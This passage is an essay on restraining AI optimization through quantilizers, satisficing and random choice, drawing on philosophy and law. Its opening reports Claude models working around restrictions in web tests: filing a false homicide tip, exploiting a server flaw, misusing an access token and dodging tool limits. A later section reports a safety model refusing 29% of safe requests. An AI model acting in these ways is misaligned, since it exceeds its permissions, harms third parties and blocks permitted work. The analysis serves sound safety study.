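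Some AI systems already act on the open internet, where they can meet situations their developers did not plan for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions that the company's Claude models took on real websites, mostly during tests. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company described most of these cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping."

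Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam.

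Whether a limit based on how often people do something would have prevented this depends on which people the AI is compared with. People who read about an unsolved murder very rarely invent a sighting, but people who test web forms routinely enter invented text. An AI that imitated testers might have sent the tip without optimizing anything, and Anthropic's explanation is that Claude seemed only to be producing example content. Reducing the optimization pressure would not help in that case.

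A reasonable tester would have noticed that the form Claude submitted went to the police and that the murder was real. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had forbidden Claude to make purchases, open accounts, log in, enter personal data or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Under agency law, that gap would not count as permission, because no sensible employee would think their employer wanted them to send detectives a false statement.

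The table applies each standard to one example of each kind of behaviour in the report. The frequencies are guesses.

| What Claude did | Quantilizer based on human frequency | Reasonable care | Reasonable view of its authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent an invented tip to the police | Rare if it copies ordinary visitors, common if it copies testers | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Used a software flaw to run commands on a university's server | Rare, since few people would or could | Ruled out | Ruled out |
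| Used a state agency's access token to query a database without paying | Depends on how many researchers would | Probably ruled out | Ruled out unless the user had approved it |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages | Probably common | Probably allowed, since little harm was foreseeable | Ruled out if it understood the purpose of the limits |

The database case shows how a quantilizer can make an occasional human lapse common. Suppose 5% of researchers would use the token and the rest would stop. Using the token ranks above stopping because it finishes the task. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would use the token half the time. If only 1 researcher in 10,000 would use the token, the quantilizer would use it 1 time in 1,000.

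The link-shortening case shows how negligence and agency law differ. Negligence depends on harm, and a careful person might not have seen any. But an agent acts subject to the principal's control, so it should respect a restriction even when breaking it seems harmless.

To compare Claude's behaviour with human frequencies, we would also need to know how often Claude did these things. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of test runs in which they occurred. We therefore cannot tell whether Claude behaved worse than a person doing the same work would have.

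The reasonable-person standard doesn't require a rate, but someone must judge what was foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that an AI may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, which makes it hard to say that a user should have foreseen any one of them. That should become easier as reports like Anthropic's help make the risks widely known. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that courts assess foreseeability objectively, so a defendant company's own documents don't determine what a reasonable person would have foreseen.

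Courts judge conduct afterwards, whereas an AI needs an answer before it acts. With the confirmation checkpoints in *Acting with AI*, a person would have seen the tip before it was sent, although someone who has to approve thousands of forms may stop reading them. Anthropic took the blunter step of turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked.

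A language model could also be used to judge what is reasonable. Patel and colleagues asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 legal questions, such as how long a traffic stop should take. The models' answers broadly followed people's, but they varied less, tended to favour the government and corporations, and were closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated people. The lack of variety matters for safety because a model that always makes the same mistake will approve the same bad action every time.

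Designers could use such a judge to remove unreasonable plans and then quantilize over the rest. Suppose the judge has a 90% chance of recognizing the charity's fraud. A maximizer that takes the top-ranked plan among those that pass has an expected harm of 100. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected harm of 10 without the judge and about 1 with it. If the fraud always fools the judge, the maximizer's expected harm returns to 1,000, while the quantilizer's rises only to 10.

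## How should an agent choose among actions that are all good enough?

A threshold does not determine which acceptable action to take. If 100 plans, including the fraud, reach the charity's $20,000 threshold, the expected harm can be anything from 0 to 1,000, depending on how the AI chooses among them.

### Picking and choosing

In their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing", the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser say that people choose when they take the option they prefer, and pick when they have no preference among the options but take one anyway. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, thinks that people pick all the time, in shops and even in the voting booth, and that picking is often better than choosing because it is easier.

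In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of identical candies. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. People do take one, although Leibniz held that there can be no choice between absolutely indifferent things because a choice needs a reason. Ullmann-Margalit adds that picking need not be trivial, since the reasons for two very important options can also be equally balanced.

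In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from tossing a coin and from acting on a hunch, and concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. A person can pick without following any rule they could state, but a program needs a rule, even if it is only to take the first item on a list. Designers therefore have to decide how an AI will pick.

Unlike identical candies, some of the charity's acceptable plans may be hard to compare. A dinner might strengthen ties with old donors, while a street appeal might reach new ones. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses "hard cases" of this kind, in which each option has reasons in its favour but those reasons don't settle which to choose. But if two plans differ only in that one raises $20,000 and the other $25,000, the charity still has a reason to prefer the second.

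Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, describes a view on which someone could choose any option that is good enough, even if another is better. It distinguishes reasons that require an act from reasons that only justify it. Ignoring a requiring reason is wrong unless something outweighs it, but people are free to ignore a reason that only justifies. On this view, the extra value of a better option requires people to take it only if the alternative isn't good enough. Someone offered a choice between 9 million units of well-being and 9 million and one could take either, because the 9 million units justify both choices. Tucker compares this to Buridan's ass, a donkey between two equally good bales of hay, which has the same reason to eat from either. He defends the view against objections but says nobody has yet given a good argument for it.

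### Preventing good for no reason

In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, the philosopher Ben Bradley (2006) objects that a permission to settle for less allows too much. He examines several versions of the view and argues that all of them let people bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one.

In one version, an act is right if its utility reaches a fixed number n, or if no available act has a higher utility. Suppose the charity's threshold is $20,000 and donors have already pledged $25,000. A volunteer who tears up $5,000 of the pledges does nothing wrong on this version, because the charity still has $20,000, even though destroying pledges is much harder to excuse than declining to raise another $5,000.

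Tim Mulgan's example is about the means an agent uses. Mary is standing on a bridge above a runaway trolley with ten passengers. She can stop it by throwing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander, Bob, whose body would fall in front of it. If saving ten lives while killing one person is good enough, satisficing permits her to shoot Bob, even though the sandbag would save everyone. The charity's fraud is similar because it meets the threshold, as the honest plans do.

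Rogers (2010), in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, replies that people may do less than the best only if doing better would require them to make a comparatively significant sacrifice. The volunteer avoids no sacrifice by tearing up the pledges, and Mary would sacrifice little or nothing by throwing the sandbag, so neither may do less than the best.

Bradley had already considered a version that mentions sacrifice, and objected that it still gives the wrong answer in some cases, such as when a volunteer lets $5,000 go to waste to avoid a two-minute phone call. The volunteer has a reason, but a poor one. Rogers calls this "inappropriate" prevention of good, as opposed to "gratuitous" prevention, which happens for no reason. Requiring the sacrifice to be significant is meant to rule out both. Rogers accepts that judging significance is largely a matter of intuition.

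Under Rogers's final version, an agent may also pass up very small gains. Someone relaxing on a bench doesn't have to get up and buy a candy bar, because the extra enjoyment would be too slight to justify the effort.

### Taking the best, the first or the safest

A simpler way to meet Bradley's objection is to require the agent to take the best acceptable option, so that it never prevents good for no reason. But this makes the threshold pointless, because if any plan reaches $20,000, the top-ranked plan does too, and the best acceptable plan is then the best plan overall. Simon's firm follows this rule, which would lead the charity's AI to commit the fraud every time.

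Bradley's objection has less force here anyway, because an AI's designers can't assume that a plan with a higher score is really better.

The AI could instead take the first acceptable plan it finds, but then its choice depends on the order in which it searches. If it starts with the plans that bring in money fastest, it might reach the fraud early. If it starts with last year's plan and tries larger and larger changes, it will probably stop at something familiar. In both cases the search order works as a second criterion, although the designers may not have thought of it as one.

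Designers can also give the AI a second criterion. Among the plans that reach $20,000, the AI might prefer those that are easiest to undo or have the fewest side effects. It then has a reason to pass over a $25,000 plan, so the choice isn't gratuitous, and it no longer tries to maximize proceeds.

### Aiming for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents a design of this kind, developed under the supervision of Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The agent's goal is an "aspiration", a range within which the expected total of some measure should fall. The range can have an upper limit, so an agent that pushes the total as high as possible may overshoot it.

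An aspiration can cover several measures at once, and the agent never combines them into a single score. For example, a shopper might ask for ten apples or oranges, in any mixture, for at most one euro each on average.

With one measure, the method works roughly as follows:

1. For each available action, calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that are still possible after it.
2. Select a candidate action, using any criterion.
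3. Shift the target range by the smallest amount that makes it fit what is possible after the candidate, and shrink it if it is too wide.
4. If the target had to shift, pair the candidate with an action whose target lies on the other side of the original. Set their probabilities so that the two targets average out to the original one.
5. Take one of the actions, work out the target for the new situation, and repeat.

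Suppose the charity wants its spring and autumn campaigns to raise an expected total of $18,000 to $22,000. It can plan the autumn campaign to raise anything from $0 to $10,000.

| Spring plan | Expected spring proceeds | Expected totals still possible | Target after choosing this plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | $5,000 | $5,000–$15,000 | $11,000–$15,000 |
| Auction | $12,000 | $12,000–$22,000 | $18,000–$22,000 |
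| Gala | $21,000 | $21,000–$31,000 | $21,000–$25,000 |

If the candidate is the auction, the AI can hold it and aim for another $6,000 to $10,000 in the autumn. If the candidate is the letters, the AI can choose randomly between the letters and the gala. A 30% chance of sending the letters and a 70% chance of holding the gala gives an average target of $18,000 to $22,000.

The targets at each step average to a range within the previous target, so the expected total must fall within the original range. This guarantee holds only if the original target is achievable and the AI correctly predicts the effects of its actions.

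The guarantee covers only the average. In the example, the AI could aim for about $20,000 with the auction, or choose randomly between the letters and the gala and miss the range either way. As with a threshold on expected score, a long shot can also qualify, such as a fraud with a 2% chance of raising $1 million. The design's safety therefore depends heavily on how the AI selects its candidates.

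Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for this choice. One is to prefer actions that make the total less variable, which would count against the long-shot fraud. Another is to stay close to a default policy, such as one learned from people.

A third criterion is low "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. If the agent has N actions left to choose from, each with a certain and final result, its disordering potential is ln N, or about 0.7 for two actions and 6.9 for a thousand. The criterion steers the agent away from having a great many options, which is close to what Turner and Tadepalli mean by power. It might not rule out the charity's fraud, since a dishonest letter need not give the AI more control over the future than an honest one.

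Criteria that consider only the current step can sound cautious yet lead to weeks of maximum effort. Suppose an AI has five weeks to raise $30,000 and can raise up to $8,000 a week. It could raise $6,000 every week. If it instead raises as little as it can each week while keeping the target within reach, it will raise nothing in the first week, $6,000 in the second, and the maximum in each of the last three. If it tries to keep its remaining target near the middle of what it can still raise, it will raise the maximum in the first two weeks and then slow down. Dima and colleagues also describe criteria that take later steps into account, but these require more computation.

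The published tests mostly concern speed. In randomly generated decision problems, the work needed to set up the method grew roughly in proportion to the number of measures. Dima and colleagues also report promising early results with an agent that learned from experience using a single measure. They report no test of whether the safety criteria reduce harm.

### When the safety criterion is wrong

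A safety criterion is itself a proxy, so an AI that optimizes it can exploit any mistake in it, as with the side-effect penalty in the pink-car example. Suppose the charity's AI chooses the acceptable plan expected to lead to the fewest complaints. If the fraud's victims would never find out, the fraud might rank first by this criterion too.

Dima and colleagues therefore recommend against simply minimizing their criteria. They suggest a "softmin" rule, which makes safer-looking actions more likely without always taking the safest-looking one. The probability of each action is proportional to

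e^(−β × penalty)

where the penalty combines the safety criteria and β controls how much they matter. This is the same kind of rule as soft best-of-n, with a penalty in place of a score, so a larger β brings it closer to always taking the lowest penalty. Dima and colleagues also regard the randomness as a safeguard in itself, as in a quantilizer.

Suppose β is 1 and the AI applies the rule to the 100 acceptable plans. If the criterion works, the fraud has a penalty of 2 and the honest plans have none. If it fails, the fraud has no penalty and the honest plans each have a penalty of 2. The table gives the expected harm in each case.

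| How the AI selects a plan | Criterion works | Criterion fails |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 10 |
| Softmin | 1.4 | 69 |
| Lowest penalty | 0 | 1,000 |

With these numbers, softmin does less expected harm than random selection if the criterion's chance of failing is below about 1 in 8. Always choosing the action with the lowest penalty is better than softmin only if that chance is below about 1 in 700.

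Softmin also limits optimization pressure if the penalties have a limited range. Here it can make a plan at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely as random selection from the acceptable plans would. Since random selection from the top 100 has a pressure of 10, the total can't exceed about 74. The limit rises quickly as β increases, and at β = 3 it would be useless in this example.

### When no option meets every standard

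The more standards a designer sets, the more likely it is that no option meets them all. Simon's answer was to lower a standard or keep looking. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for which standard to lower and when to stop, drawing on the economist Reinhard Selten's theory of aspiration adaptation.

Their system, Bartleby-1.2, is a small language model adapted to decide which of several actions proposed by a software agent should go ahead. It rates each action from 0 to 4 on four goals, such as keeping the computer system intact. The operator sets a standard and a minimum, or "floor", for each goal. The operator also ranks the goals by urgency and names one that should give way first. There are four possible situations:

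- *Some action meets every standard with room to spare.* The system raises the standard for the most urgent goal that has room by one step.
- *Some action meets every standard, but there is no room to raise them.* The standards stay the same, and the order of urgency settles any ties.
- *No action meets every standard.* The system lowers the standard for the designated goal by one step, but never below its floor.
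- *Every action falls below some floor.* The system refuses them all.

Suppose the charity's goals are care for donors, proceeds and speed, each with a standard of 3, and the system lowers the standard for speed first. If the best available plan is a letter campaign rated 4 for care, 3 for proceeds and 2 for speed, the system lowers the standard for speed to 2 and accepts the plan. But if the only proposals are the fraud and weekly calls to the lonely widower, and both fall below the floor for care, the system refuses both.

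Raising the standards could gradually bring back some of the pressure to maximize. If proceeds are the most urgent goal and plans keep exceeding the standard for them, that standard will keep rising towards 4. This is still milder than always taking the top-ranked plan, because with only five levels, many plans might share the top rating. The floors also depend on accurate ratings, since the floor for care won't stop the fraud if the system gives it a 4.

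Hegelich and colleagues tested the system on computer security decisions. It refused all 80 sets of proposals in which every option was harmful, while a model that had to choose one never refused. But a model without Selten's rules also refused all 80 when it was given the option to refuse.

Selten's rules were more useful when the operator's priorities changed. In one set of tests, Bartleby-1.2 responded correctly to 47 of 48 such changes, compared with about 73% for a model that read the priorities in its prompt. In another set, which the team had fixed before training, Bartleby-1.2 got only 15 of 30 right. Overall, it scored 83% on the first set, compared with 78% for the other model, and 81.5% on the second, compared with 85.5%.

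Bartleby-1.2 also refused about 29% of the time in tests where a safe option was available, although it never approved a harmful option in those tests. The model without Selten's rules refused only 12.5% of the time in the same tests. If the charity's request were refused unnecessarily, someone would have to find another plan. During a cyberattack, the delay caused by a refusal could do damage.

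## Is it morally defensible for an AI to choose at random?

A quantilizer usually has to choose at random because it caps the probability of each action at p/q, where p is the action's base probability. If p is smaller than q, the cap is below 1, so the AI can never be certain to take that action. With q = 0.1, the cap for each of the charity's 1,000 plans is 1%, so the AI has to spread its choice over at least 100 of them.

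An AI could stay within the ceiling without choosing at random if some action were common enough. In the smaller charity with five plans, a typical fundraiser sends letters 40% of the time. An AI that always sent letters would make them 2.5 times as likely, which is within the limit of 5 set by q = 0.2. But it would only be doing what people often do anyway. To use rarer plans at all, it has to leave part of the choice to chance.

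### Three reasons to draw lots

One reason to draw lots is fairness. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and are alike in every way that matters. The philosopher John Broome says that each has a claim to it, meaning a reason of fairness to receive it. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, build on his view that a lottery gives the loser a "surrogate satisfaction", the next best thing to the kidney. If one patient's claim is a little stronger, that patient should get a better chance, but the other should still get some.

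John Taurek applied a similar idea to rescues in 1977. He suggested that if he could save either five people or one, he might toss a coin, because that would give all six the same chance of survival. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, agrees that the coin toss is the fair procedure. But he would save the five without a toss, because he thinks the greater good outweighs the unfairness.

A draw is also a convenient way to pick between equally good options, although any other way of picking would do as well.

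The remaining reason to choose at random is to protect against unknown errors. Medical researchers use chance to decide which patients get a new treatment. Ronald Fisher defended randomized experiments in 1935, arguing that nobody can list every difference that might distort the results.

The case for quantilizers depends on this last reason. Fundraising plans have no claim to fair treatment, and the AI estimates that some of the top 100 are better than others. A quantilizer does not run a fair lottery even when it is choosing which of five patients gets a kidney and the base distribution gives each patient an equal chance.

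| Strength of claim | Chance in a weighted lottery | Chance with a quantilizer (q = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 27% | 50% |
| 3 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 13% | 0% |
| 1 | 7% | 0% |

The quantilizer treats the two strongest claims alike and ignores the other three.

Jain and colleagues also argue for randomizing because software can misjudge people, and if many organizations use the same software, they will all make the same mistake. Suppose ten employers use a program that wrongly ranks a good applicant near the bottom, and they all hire from the top. The applicant gets no offers. If each employer instead gave the applicant an independent 10% chance, the applicant would have a 65% chance of at least one offer. This argument is close to the case for quantilizing, except that randomizing here helps people near the bottom of the ranking, whom a quantilizer would discard.

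### An ambulance dispatcher

Suppose an AI chooses ambulance routes. For one call there are ten routes, with estimated times of 6, 7, 8 and so on up to 15 minutes, and a typical human dispatcher would be equally likely to use any of them. A maximizer takes the 6-minute route. A quantilizer with q = 0.3 picks at random, with equal probability, from the routes that take 6, 7 and 8 minutes, for an average of 7. If the estimates are right, the patient waits one minute longer on average than with the maximizer, and two minutes longer at worst.

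But the estimates might leave out some delays, such as waiting at a railway crossing. Suppose the designers know that hidden delays average half a minute across the ten routes, or five minutes in total, but don't know which routes have them. The last column shows the average time if all five minutes fall where they would increase it most.

| Rule | Average estimated time | Average time in the worst case |
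|---|---|---|
| Always take the 6-minute route | 6 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Always take the 7-minute route | 7 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Draw among the 6-, 7- and 8-minute routes | 7 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Draw among all ten | 10.5 minutes | 11 minutes |

With this much hidden delay, no other rule has a better worst case than the draw among the top three.

### Acting against the best estimate

The dispatcher's AI estimates that one route is the fastest but sends the ambulance another way two times out of three. The economist Robert Aumann found it hard to accept that "serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin."

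Icard (2019) sets out the mathematical version of this objection in *Why Be Random?*. The expected value of a random choice is the average of the options' expected values, weighted by each option's probability of being chosen. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so a random choice can't have a higher expected value than the best single option.

The same problem arises when the estimates are uncertain. Suppose the designers think the 6-minute route has a 50% chance of a hidden five-minute delay and the other routes have none. The 6-minute route then takes 8.5 minutes on average, and the draw among the top three takes about 7.8, but always taking the 7-minute route is better still. If the delay is equally likely to be on any of the ten routes, the 6-minute route remains the fastest on average. Whatever probabilities the designers assign, some single route does at least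 as well as the draw. The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that every random method has a better nonrandom alternative that takes more thought.

Icard replies that the argument works only for an agent that has probabilities to use. An agent that can't work them out before it has to act should do whatever looks best at that point, which may be to choose at random. For example, a footballer taking a penalty who can't outguess the goalkeeper can still get an even chance of picking the right side by choosing at random.

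Designers who can limit the average hidden harm but have no idea where it is are in a similar position. If they knew that only the estimate for the top-ranked route was unreliable, the AI could always take the second-ranked route.

Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, examines several ways to justify random choice and concludes that it is hard to accept any of them without some difficult consequences. If an ambulance dispatcher chooses at random to guard against an opponent, the patient loses a minute even though nobody builds railway crossings to defeat dispatchers. This caution makes more sense when a mistake could be catastrophic than when it would cause a five-minute delay.

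Choosing at random can help when an AI faces a real opponent. Suppose a dishonest contractor learns how to push its bid to the top of an AI's ranking. An AI that always takes the top bid will hire that contractor every time, while one that picks uniformly at random from the top 100 will hire it 1% of the time. Icard's argument doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the way an agent chooses has no effect on the situation it faces. Spiekermann (2022) notes in *Good reasons for losers* that resistance to manipulation is also a traditional reason for lotteries.

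### What to tell the patient

Suppose the AI randomly picks the 8-minute route, the roads are clear, and the patient suffers an injury that would have been prevented if the ambulance had arrived two minutes earlier. The patient asks why the AI didn't choose the fastest route.

Spiekermann thinks people who run a lottery owe the losers a reason to accept the result. A good reason is that the chances were fair and the loser could easily have won. This is true of the patient, since a different random number would have brought the ambulance in 6 minutes. But it doesn't answer the complaint. Someone who loses a draw for a kidney loses it to another person with an equal claim, whereas nobody else was competing for the 6-minute route, and the patient would certainly have had it without the draw.

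A better answer defends the policy of choosing at random. The dispatcher could say that any estimate might be badly wrong, nobody knows which ones are, and the draw protects every caller from an AI that always takes the worst route by mistake.

Philosophers disagree about whether such an answer is enough. Contractualists judge a policy by whether anyone could reasonably object to it. Some, including Johann Frick, consider each person's prospects before anyone knows who will lose. Frick's example is a virus that would kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Frick defends the second vaccine because it offers every child better prospects. Other contractualists object that about 1,000 children would die, and that their complaints are far stronger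 than a complaint about a paralysed leg.

Spiekermann accepts that prospects matter but wants a justification that still holds once the outcome is known. Suppose the vaccine kills exactly the children who have a certain gene, and there is no time to test for it. Each child's chance looks the same as before, but it would be false to tell the victims that they could easily have been among the healthy ones.

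The same distinction separates two groups of ambulance patients. Suppose the 6-minute route to one village has a crossing that delays every ambulance. If the AI always takes that route, no patient in the village has any chance of a quick rescue. With the draw, even a patient whose ambulance gets stuck had a two-in-three chance of avoiding the crossing. The draw is therefore easier to justify to people who suffer from a hidden fault, but harder to justify to people who lose two minutes on a clear road.

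The defence of the policy also has to be true. Suppose each extra minute lowers a patient's chance of survival by two percentage points. If the estimates are accurate, the random draw leads to about 20 more deaths in every 1,000 calls. A dispatcher can check the estimates against records of past journeys. If the route estimated at 6 minutes usually takes 12, the designers should correct the estimate, but if it does usually take 6, the AI should choose that route. The draw is therefore hard to defend once the designers have good records.

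### Do chances still count afterwards?

The economist Peter Diamond started a related dispute in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to something they can't share, and it would be equally good for either to have it. John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to Ann, because the toss leads to one of two equally good outcomes. Diamond objected that the toss is better because it gives Bob a "fair shake".

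In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning doubts that a chance is worth anything once it has failed. If you lost a coin toss for a rescue, and the authorities offered to cancel the result and hold a new lottery with worse odds for you, you would gladly accept. It would be strange to complain that they had taken away the benefit of your original 50% chance. Henning finds no convincing argument that a rescuer must hold a lottery, and thinks that simply picking someone may be permissible.

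Lazenby (2014) holds in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* that a fair chance counts for something but can never outweigh a fairer outcome.

In 1983, Peter Hammond raised another problem for Diamond. After the coin has landed in Ann's favour, Bob again has no chance. If giving him one was a good reason for the first toss, it seems an equally good reason for another, and so on without end.

The main defence of a quantilizer doesn't depend on whether Harsanyi or Diamond is right, because it treats the random draw as a way to limit harm, not as a benefit in itself. Their dispute matters when two policies do the same expected harm to different people. Suppose one policy delays every ambulance to the same village, while the other delays ambulances to one of ten similar villages, chosen at random for each call. On Harsanyi's view, the two are equally good if the total harm is the same. On Diamond's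 view, the second is better because it is fairer, so designers also have fairness as a reason to randomize.

### Checking a random choice

After a death, investigators would want to run the AI again to see why it chose the route it did. If it chooses at random, it might pick a different route each time.

The operator can largely solve this by keeping a log of the routes, their estimated times, their base probabilities, the value of q and the random number. Computers usually generate such numbers from a starting value called a seed, so an investigator who has the seed can reproduce the draw. If anyone could profit from predicting the draw, the operator should keep the seed secret until afterwards.

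Spiekermann would ask whether a seed from long ago still gives the loser a good reason to accept the result. One of his examples reuses numbers from a lottery that assigned students to universities 25 years earlier. With a different number, the loser would have studied in another city and become a rather different person, so telling them "you could easily have won" is not very convincing. A stored seed avoids most of this problem, because a different seed would have changed the ambulance's route without changing the patient's earlier life.

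Checking whether the draws are fair requires logs from many calls. If they are fair, each of the three routes should come up about 100 times in 300 calls like this one, and the 6-minute route would be very unlikely to come up 150 times.

A well-meaning operator might cause such a pattern by drawing again whenever the result looks slow. Drawing once more whenever the first result isn't the 6-minute route raises that route's probability from 33% to 56%, which already exceeds the ceiling. If the operator keeps drawing until that route comes up, the AI has become a maximizer. The log therefore has to include the draws the operator discarded.

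Drawing again is sometimes justified. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, discusses a case from Gerard Vong in which two sailors, A and B, fall overboard and the ship has only one buoy. B wins a draw for it, but before the captain can throw it, C and D fall in too. If B, C and D then drew with equal odds, C and D would each have had a 1 in 3 chance overall, and A and B only 1 in 6, just because they fell in earlier. Le Blevennec suggests giving B a 50% chance in the second draw and C and D 25% each. This takes account of B's win and gives all four sailors a 1 in 4 chance overall.

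A dispatcher's AI may also have to draw again, for example when an accident blocks the chosen road. It too should track overall chances, although its purpose is to keep every route below its ceiling.

### Where a random choice is easier to defend

The charity has a much better case for randomizing than the dispatcher does. Passing over the top-ranked plan costs it a few thousand dollars at most, while a bad plan could do enormous harm of a kind nobody has thought to test for. The charity also doesn't owe any donor the plan with the highest estimated proceeds. The case is even stronger if outsiders could manipulate the ranking.

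Random choice is hardest to defend when people have a right to equal treatment or to the best available effort. Suppose an AI that recommends prison sentences randomly picks six months for one offender and eight for another who committed the same crime in the same circumstances. The second offender can complain that the difference is arbitrary, and telling them they could easily have got six months supports that complaint. A doctor who knows from good trials that one treatment works best has no reason to choose at random among the top three.

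The people who choose the list, the base distribution and q remain responsible for those choices, whichever plan the AI draws. If the charity suspected that one plan was a fraud and left it on the list, the victims could blame the charity even though the plan had only a 1% chance of being drawn.

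## Do the moral reasons for doing less than the best apply to an AI?

The main moral reasons for letting people do less than the best concern what they would have to give up to do more. An AI with no interests of its own would give up nothing, so the same principles would require it to do the best it could. Designers usually limit an AI's optimization for a different reason: its highest-scoring action may not be the best one.

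### Permission to favour one's own life

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, starts from the complaint that consequentialism lets people spend time on their own projects only as far as this serves the general good. A volunteer who plays in a band at weekends would have to show that the band does more good than extra fundraising would.

Scheffler's remedy is an agent-centred prerogative, a moral permission to give one's own interests more weight than they have from an impartial view. Suppose act a would have a better outcome than act b. The agent may still choose b if

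value of a − value of b ≤ M × (what the agent would sacrifice by choosing a instead of b)

where M is the extra weight the agent may give to their own interests. The condition has to hold for every act that is better than b. Scheffler does not give a value for M, and he leaves open whether some sacrifices are too great for morality ever to require.

Suppose a volunteer could raise $25,000 instead of $20,000 by giving up ten weekends, and that losing those weekends is, from an impartial view, as bad as the charity losing $1,000. If M is 10, the volunteer may settle for $20,000, because the $5,000 shortfall is less than 10 × $1,000. If M is 3, the volunteer has to do the extra work, because the shortfall is more than 3 × $1,000. Dividing the shortfall by the sacrifice gives 5, a ratio of extra good to extra burden much like Weber's.

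Scheffler rejects a simpler arrangement in which people must do what is best half the time and may do anything they like the other half. It would split each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, with no moral limits on the egoist.

The prerogative never forbids anyone from doing the best. A volunteer who gives up their weekends anyway does something admirable that morality does not require.

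However, the formula doesn't distinguish doing harm from failing to help. With M at 10, it would let the volunteer steal $1,000 even if the theft left the world $5,000 worse off. Scheffler modified the prerogative in a later essay to answer an objection from Shelly Kagan and others. In *Does consequentialism demand too much?*, Kagan also rejects Scheffler's underlying argument that morality should recognize that people have their own point of view, independent of the impartial one.

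For an AI with no interests, the sacrifice is always zero, so the right-hand side of the formula is zero whatever the value of M. The principle that frees people from having to maximize would therefore never allow this AI to choose a plan that is worse than another.

The principle would require the AI to do what is actually best, so it would not permit the charity's fraud. But it gives the AI no reason to hold back from a plan that appears best.

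### Permission based on willpower

Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, measures the burden on an agent by mental effort instead of by loss. He compares two people who would lose the same share of their savings to charity. One has to decide to give the money. The other set up the payment while sleepwalking, got used to the idea in a dream, and now only has to let the payment go through. Chappell thinks morality is more demanding for the first person.

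His principle sets a limit, X, on the willpower that morality can require. An act is permissible if every alternative that would do more good takes more than X units of willpower and more than the act itself takes. Suppose X is 5 and the volunteer has four honest plans.

| Plan | Willpower needed | Proceeds | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 2 | $10,000 | No, because the auction raises more within the limit |
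| Auction | 5 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Dinner | 9 | $22,000 | No, because the gala raises more for the same willpower |
| Gala | 9 | $25,000 | Yes |

The volunteer may raise less only if raising more would take more willpower. This avoids Bradley's objection that satisficing allows people to prevent good for no reason.

Chappell sets the limit X at the amount of willpower a person must be willing to use to show adequate concern for others. Selfish people find it harder to behave decently, so their limit is higher. Otherwise they could use their selfishness as an excuse.

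In *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (*Ergo*), Slater objects that this principle still permits terrible acts. His argument depends on a case where the agent may do nothing, because any rescue would demand too much. Suppose one rescue takes 5 units of effort and does 10 units of good, while another takes very slightly more effort and does 10,000. Under the principle, the agent may choose the first, because nothing better is available for 5 units of effort.

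The recipe also works for Mary, who can stop a runaway trolley by pushing a sandbag or by shooting Bob. Suppose she would lose her legs on the way to either the sandbag or the gun, so morality can't require her to help. If shooting Bob takes slightly less willpower than pushing the sandbag, the principle permits her to shoot him.

Slater considers several repairs:

- *Require the best act at roughly the same level of effort.* Suppose a donor finds any gift from £50 to £99 about equally hard, but £100 noticeably harder. £50 would save one child and £100 would save two. The donor would have to give £99, which saves one child and buys some toys.
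- *Repeat the comparison from each new level.* The donor would have to move from £99 to £100, and then keep going. This brings back the extreme demands that the theory was meant to avoid.
- *Compare the extra good with the extra effort.* This handles the simple cases. But someone who hates Bob might need enormous willpower to walk towards the sandbag instead of the gun, and would then be allowed to kill him.
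- *Use the effort a typical person would need.* This protects Bob, but it no longer measures how hard the act is for the person who has to do it, which was the reason for considering willpower in the first place.

Chappell discusses a case that comes close to an AI's situation. Adam has taken a pill that temporarily removes his emotional attachments. He can save either his best friend or five strangers. He judges that saving the strangers would be morally better, and he could do it without inner struggle, although he knows he will be devastated when the pill wears off. Chappell is inclined to say that Adam must save the strangers, because he can't use ordinary human weakness as an excuse.

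An AI without feelings is always in Adam's position, and it will not grieve later. If following the best plan takes no willpower, Chappell's principle requires the AI to follow it.

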